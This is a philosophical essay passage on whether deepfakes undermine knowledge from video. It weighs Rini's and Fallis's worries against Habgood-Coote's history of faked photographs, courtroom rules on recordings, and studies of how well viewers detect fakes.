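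The Antarctic server is a harder case. Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can threaten knowledge even when none exist, as long as they probably would exist in that environment. P(R|not S) is a probability, so it depends on how readily someone would have faked this event, whether or not anyone has. A viewer in London can ignore the server, but she has to take account of people who are willing to fake a video of the minister and post it where she will see it.

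Sorell also objects that technical quality matters less than philosophers suppose. A secret recording in which the film producer Harvey Weinstein appears to admit touching a woman's breast helped to discredit him. Its poor sound made it more convincing, because people would expect that from a hidden microphone and a polished recording might have seemed staged.

He also cites an experiment in which Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people one of three versions of the Obama deepfake with Jordan Peele's words, and asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit". The share who said yes was 14.9% after a 4-second clip, 16.4% after a 26-second clip, and 16.9% after the full video, which reveals the trick. Sorell concludes that a deepfake's high quality isn't enough to convince people. But just over 35% of those who saw the 4-second clip and 36.9% of those who saw the 26-second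 clip said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. The clips seem to have left people unsure more often than they fooled them, and this uncertainty is the harm Rini worries about most.

Sorell doubts that this will matter much in American politics. Millions of people watched the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 live on television, and many have since explained it away, so he doesn't see what deepfakes could add. He may be right about committed partisans, but Fallis's argument is about the quality of the evidence, and it applies best to people whom good evidence would have persuaded. Sorell himself says that if activists released a swarm of deepfakes about one candidate, each would make the others less believable. Presumably they would also make a genuine video of that candidate less believable to people it would otherwise have persuaded.

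### How well people spot fakes

In 2023 Habgood-Coote wrote that most deepfakes were "superbly janky", citing examples from 2022. In a fake of President Zelensky, the head sat off-centre on the neck and the skin didn't match. In one of Vladimir Putin, the teeth appeared and disappeared. A fake Elon Musk in a cryptocurrency scam sounded like a text reader and moved his head mechanically back and forth. Habgood-Coote accepted that convincing deepfakes might arrive soon, but thought these examples showed how difficult convincing ones were to make.

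This matters for Fallis's measure, because a fake that anyone can recognise is like a king snake with the wrong stripes. Suppose viewers could spot nine in ten of the 45 fakes about ministers, and never mistook a genuine video for a fake. They would accept only four or five fakes, and a viewer could again be 92% sure of the minister's guilt. If viewers did no better than chance, they would reject genuine videos as often as fakes, and would be only 53% sure after watching one they accepted.

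Some research puts viewers near the bottom of this range. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, reports findings that people do no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos. It also reports that people in a 2021 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues overestimated their ability to do so. Habgood-Coote's examples were therefore already a poor guide in 2021 to what the better fakes could do. Fakes don't always have to be good, either, because people expect voices on the phone to sound a little off, just as they expect a hidden microphone to crackle. In 2019, as Cavedon-Taylor recounts, fraudsters used a deepfaked voice on the phone to take roughly £200,000 from the head of a British energy firm.

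Habgood-Coote notes that studies comparing people with detection software have used untrained people, and training might help. Ordinary viewers can also consider a clip's source, which people judging an isolated clip can't do.

These results don't measure P(R|not S), which depends on how often people fake events as well as how often viewers notice. If hardly anyone fakes videos of ministers taking bribes, such videos could be reliable even where viewers spot no fakes. They could be unreliable even where viewers spot nine fakes in ten, if fakers respond by making ten times as many.

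## What the history of faked photographs shows

Habgood-Coote thinks people can keep learning from video as long as nobody breaks its norms catastrophically. He uses the history of photography to argue that deepfakes are not a catastrophe, drawing much of it from *Faking It*, Mia Fineman's book on manipulation before Photoshop. Nineteenth-century photographers had trouble capturing a landscape without overexposing the sky, so many added a sky from a separate negative, often using the same one in several pictures. Portrait studios employed artists to flatter their clients. Photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep retouched pictures out of their exhibitions.

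Borrowed clouds did little harm, but some photographers went much further.

### Appert, the *Graphic* and the press

In 1871 the French government crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had held the city for two months. Eugène Appert, a portrait photographer, then made a series of pictures of the Commune's crimes, including executions by firing squad. He photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, and replaced the actors' heads with those of communards, some of whom he had photographed in prison. He then painted in smoke and blood and labelled the pictures with dates and names. They sold widely as prints and postcards.

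It is unclear how many people the photographs fooled. In the short version of his argument that he wrote for Cardiff University, Habgood-Coote says they seem to have convinced much of the French public. In his journal article, he says only that people who knew nothing about photographic tricks probably took them seriously.

The New York *Evening Graphic*, a newspaper of the 1920s and 1930s, combined staged scenes, actors and stock photographs into what it called composographs. Many were sexualised pictures of women caught up in scandals. Habgood-Coote sees them as a precedent for deepfake pornography, and Appert's montages as a precedent for political deepfakes.

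His most important case is the American press. Until the 1880s newspapers could not print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Half-tone printing removed the need for copying, but printers kept altering the pictures. Stephen Horgan, an engraver, wrote in 1884 that "all photographs are altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they reach the newspaper.

The historian Andie Tucher explains how this changed. Reporters in the 1880s also added invented details to their stories, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s journalists had come to think of themselves as professionals committed to facts, and had turned the word into an insult. News photographers followed, appealing to the camera's objectivity, promising to tell the truth, and calling colleagues who manipulated pictures fakers. Not everyone agreed, and in 1902 a speaker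 told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking." But Habgood-Coote concludes that press photographers eventually became trusted and trustworthy, largely by changing their norms.

Predictions of disaster are also old. William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of relatives seemed to float above the sitters. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 a magazine with a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover announced that digital retouching was the end of photography as evidence of anything.

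### The dilemma

Habgood-Coote uses this history to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks deepfakes violate the norms so badly that nobody can learn from video any more. He argues that faking was just as widespread in some earlier periods. If faking made knowledge from photographs impossible then, the result is a general scepticism about recordings, which few people would accept. If people could still learn from photographs then, they can still learn from video now.

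But the scepticism can be limited to particular periods. Someone can deny that Americans learned much from newspaper photographs in 1884 and still think they learned a great deal from them in 1950, when the norms were better. This fits Goldberg's theory that the value of a recording depends on how well people are following the norms at the time. Habgood-Coote says only that manipulation was "perhaps prevalent in some periods and genres". His opponent can reply that video is now entering a period when manipulation is prevalent.

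Whether readers in the 1880s gained knowledge from news photographs depends on what the printers changed. Someone who saw a retouched photograph of a burnt-out hotel could still learn that the hotel had burned down. Habgood-Coote accepts that some changes, such as cropping, were presumably innocuous. But this weakens the comparison between the newspapers of the 1880s and a world full of deceptive deepfakes, because the more harmless the changes were, the more readers could learn from the pictures.

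He also has little evidence about readers. In the Cardiff piece he calls the illustrated press of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model of what people fear from deepfakes. He argues that if the fears were right, American readers should have become sceptical of newspaper photographs in general, whereas the result, according to Tucher, was a debate among photographers about their norms. But readers could have become sceptical while photographers debated their norms, and photographers may even have started condemning fakes because readers had stopped believing newspaper photographs.

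There is a more serious problem with using this case against Rini. She worries about people losing a check on testimony that they have relied on all their lives, but newspaper readers in 1884 had no such habit because printed news photographs were new. Tucher's history is about a profession winning trust, so it doesn't show what happens when people lose trust they have organised their lives around.

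The reform was also slow. Eighteen years passed between Horgan's remark and the 1902 speech in defence of faking, and the *Graphic* was still printing composographs in the 1930s. This gives some support to Rini's worry about harm during the transition, which Habgood-Coote doesn't discuss. New norms may come eventually, but she expects the damage to begin within a few years. The history supports her more on the length of a transition than on its harm, because it doesn't show how much harm the delay did.

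### Photographs in court

American courts are a better test in one respect, because lawyers were using photographs to settle disputes. Diamantis and colleagues describe how judges disagreed about photographs as evidence. In 1881 New York's highest court said that photographs were no different in kind, as proof, from a painter's pictures. A year later the Supreme Court of Georgia admitted a photograph of a murdered man's wound, and said it could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun".

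The New York view won, so a witness had to confirm that a photograph was accurate, and in theory the photograph only illustrated the witness's testimony. Photographs therefore had much the same status in court that Rini fears video will have. Trials carried on anyway, which is good evidence for Habgood-Coote's view that institutions can cope.

If pictures can only illustrate testimony, they can't establish what no witness saw. In a 1976 bank robbery case, the camera started only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault, so no teller could say whether the film was accurate. The film would have been useless under the older rule, but the court admitted it because other witnesses explained how the camera worked and who had handled the film. Lawyers call this basis for admitting a recording the "silent witness" theory, and some scholars now want to abandon it because of deepfakes.

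### Rini's four reasons

Rini anticipated the comparison with older fakes. She describes how Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for two girls' photographs of fairies in 1920, and how Stalin's retouchers removed his former comrades from pictures. In a footnote, Habgood-Coote includes her among writers who treat such cases as "isolated exceptions". This is unfair, because she calls them part of "a century-long trend". She then gives four reasons why deepfakes may still do more damage to the backstop than Photoshop did. Habgood-Coote doesn't discuss each reason individually, but some of what he says is relevant to them.

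One reason is that people may be more shocked to learn that moving pictures are unreliable, since these are more like ordinary experience than photographs are and people find them more gripping. Habgood-Coote's history describes how film-makers staged cavalry charges and used toy boats for naval battles during the Spanish-American War of 1898. People later came to trust film all the same, but film was only a few years old in 1898, so audiences had less trust to lose.

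Rini also argues that machine learning lets people make fakes quickly to answer a challenge. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos that showed him doing it from different angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them overnight. Habgood-Coote replies that good deepfakes take skill. The best-known Tom Cruise deepfakes, for example, needed an actor who could impersonate him. This was a reasonable reply in 2023, but people can now make a realistic video from a typed description, so Rini's point stands.

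Her third reason is that propagandists could mass-produce conflicting videos of an event until people give up trying to work out what happened. Habgood-Coote only partly answers this. The newspapers of the 1880s show that people can live with large numbers of altered pictures, but those pictures came from publishers whom readers could identify, and nobody was printing them to make readers give up on finding the truth.

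The fourth is that video has been protecting photographs, while nothing similar protects video itself. Habgood-Coote's history supports a better reply than the one he gives. On Tucher's account, press photographers won the public's trust when hardly anyone could have checked a newspaper photograph against film. So photographs can become trustworthy without video to check them against. Rini could respond that a convincing fake took darkroom skills then, and that video was needed once software had made faking easy. Still, the early history makes it more plausible that norms can provide some of this protection.

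### Technochauvinism

Habgood-Coote also thinks the debate has focused on the wrong remedies. He borrows the word "technochauvinism" from Meredith Broussard for three habits: treating social problems as technological ones, overrating what technology can do, and overlooking the people who design, run and maintain it. People who think this way put money into detection software and don't ask why so many viewers, often with good reason, distrust the media.

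Habgood-Coote's charge of relying on technical fixes applies better to the public discussion of deepfakes than to the philosophers. Rini doubts that detection will be enough, and Fallis, as Diamantis and colleagues note, mentions both better detection and the norms that govern the evening news. Nina Schick, whose book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* is one of Habgood-Coote's main targets, doesn't fit the charge well either. By his own account, she recommends technical tools, but also public awareness, support for journalism and fact-checkers, and institutions to counter political misinformation. He makes a different objection to these other proposals, which is that they defend established media without dealing with what is wrong with those media.

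Habgood-Coote suggests social remedies, such as making "deepfake" a term of criticism, as press photographers did with "faker". As an example of people enforcing norms online, he cites the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose fake Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black. He also proposes removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning forums that share it, and taking down open-source deepfake tools. He thinks these measures might cost less and achieve more than detection software.

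Habgood-Coote deliberately emphasizes pornography because he expects the worst harms to fall on women and minorities. Many of these harms don't depend on deception. A pornographic deepfake can degrade a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake. This point is important, but it doesn't count against Rini, who set these harms aside to write about knowledge.

### Norms for people nobody can identify

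Unlike a newspaper photographer, someone who uploads a deepfake anonymously may have no public identity, employer or colleagues whose opinion matters to them. Diamantis and colleagues raise a similar objection about courts, where most litigants are not professional videographers and may have much to gain from an undetectable fake. They say Habgood-Coote assumes that people will not flout the norms catastrophically, even though undetectable fakes would allow them to.

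Reddit banned its main deepfake community in early 2018, but the ban didn't stop deepfakes from spreading. By Rini's account, the security firm Deeptrace counted 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, nearly double the number from earlier that year, and 96% of them were pornographic. There might have been even more without the ban.

Norms could still influence the people who pass fakes on. The Twitter campaign didn't need to find out who was behind the fake accounts, because it warned their audience. An anonymous faker usually needs a platform or news organisation to reach many people, and these have reputations to protect. But norms can fail even when everyone knows who the publisher is, as with the *Graphic*, which was printing composographs long after the profession had begun to condemn faking.

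### Does calling a real video fake work?

Rini's argument depends less on fakes than on people dismissing genuine recordings. Politicians do try this. In 2024, as Diamantis and colleagues mention, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the huge crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. But this doesn't show that the claim helped him.

Fukuda's denial did not save his job in 2018. But this is weak evidence against Rini, because deepfakes had come to wide public attention only a few months earlier, and he said he couldn't recognise his own voice, not that someone had faked it. Rini also expects a long series of disputes to gradually reduce people's trust, so one case can't test her prediction.

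Courts have been unsympathetic to the claim that a recording might be a deepfake. In 2020 an Illinois appeals court rejected a defendant's argument that deepfakes make all recordings suspect, because he had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the ones in his case. Diamantis and colleagues agree with rulings like this. They argue that a party can attack any piece of evidence, and that calling a recording a deepfake should count for little without supporting evidence. But the Illinois ruling concerned only whether to admit the recordings, and jurors may still doubt a recording that a court has admitted.

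In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor objects that if pessimists like Rini were right, deepfakes should have affected elections by now, and there was no evidence of this as of April 2025. He cites a study of ten countries in 2023 that found little effect. He thinks this is because politics is already so full of lies and spin that deepfakes can't make it much worse, and that a more truthful politics might be more vulnerable to them. The objection is stronger against people who expect fake videos to swing elections than against Rini. Her main claim is that people will slowly become less careful about telling the truth, and election results are a poor measure of that.

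### Where the debate was left

In his survey, Cavedon-Taylor divides philosophers by whether they think deepfakes are something new or need a new kind of response. Habgood-Coote, Atencia-Linares, Artiga and Alex Barber are among those who broadly think not. Barber argues that the law can treat a racist deepfake like a racist sketch. The larger group, which thinks deepfakes or their effects are distinctive, includes Laas and Raphaël Millière. Millière points out that deepfake software does more than improve on Photoshop, because it reconstructs the whole image even when only a face seems to change.

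This division doesn't match the dispute with Rini, since Cavedon-Taylor puts Harris in the group that stresses novelty but also lists him among Rini's critics. Someone can think deepfakes are new without thinking they are very dangerous, and vice versa. Appert pasted heads by hand, whereas a deepfake program generates every pixel, but in both cases viewers mainly need to know whether the event happened.

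Several contributors expect deepfakes to become less effective by making people more sceptical. Marco Viola and Cristina Voto argue that pornographic deepfakes will become less hurtful as people learn to distrust realistic images. If so, the distrust that Rini fears would benefit the victims. Cavedon-Taylor is doubtful, and compares deepfakes to internet trolling, which became normal without becoming harmless. Diamantis and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from trolling. They argue that people learned from trolls not to believe everything they read online, and expect people to learn the same about video from deepfakes.

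They advise courts to change very little. They imagine a woman filming her dog's trick who accidentally records a car crash behind it. She has no stake in the lawsuit, and the file is still on her phone. In their view, the mere possibility of a deepfake is no reason to exclude her video. They compare proposals to exclude all such evidence to old rules that barred whole classes of witnesses, including criminal defendants and atheists, because they might lie.

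The example is convincing but easy, because the woman has no motive to lie. The reporter who recorded Fukuda did have a stake in the dispute. Diamantis and colleagues say that if courts ever exclude recordings, they should exclude only those from people with a plausible motive to lie, which might rule out hers. But they would rather let jurors weigh everything, and they say that if jurors come to distrust all recordings, the system is "working as intended". That may be true of a jury, but it doesn't help someone whose recording is genuine and whose opponent is a better liar.

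The legal scholar Edward Cheng also argues against new authentication rules, in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*. He proposes that courts authenticate evidence according to base rates of trust, meaning roughly how far people can trust that sort of evidence in general. He argues that these rates will adjust as the public learns about deepfakes, and that the existing rules can accommodate the change much as they did with photographs a century ago. But he is troubled that, if legal proof depends on trust, even good evidence may fail to persuade jurors who are inclined to distrust its source, and he asks what this will mean as society becomes more polarised.
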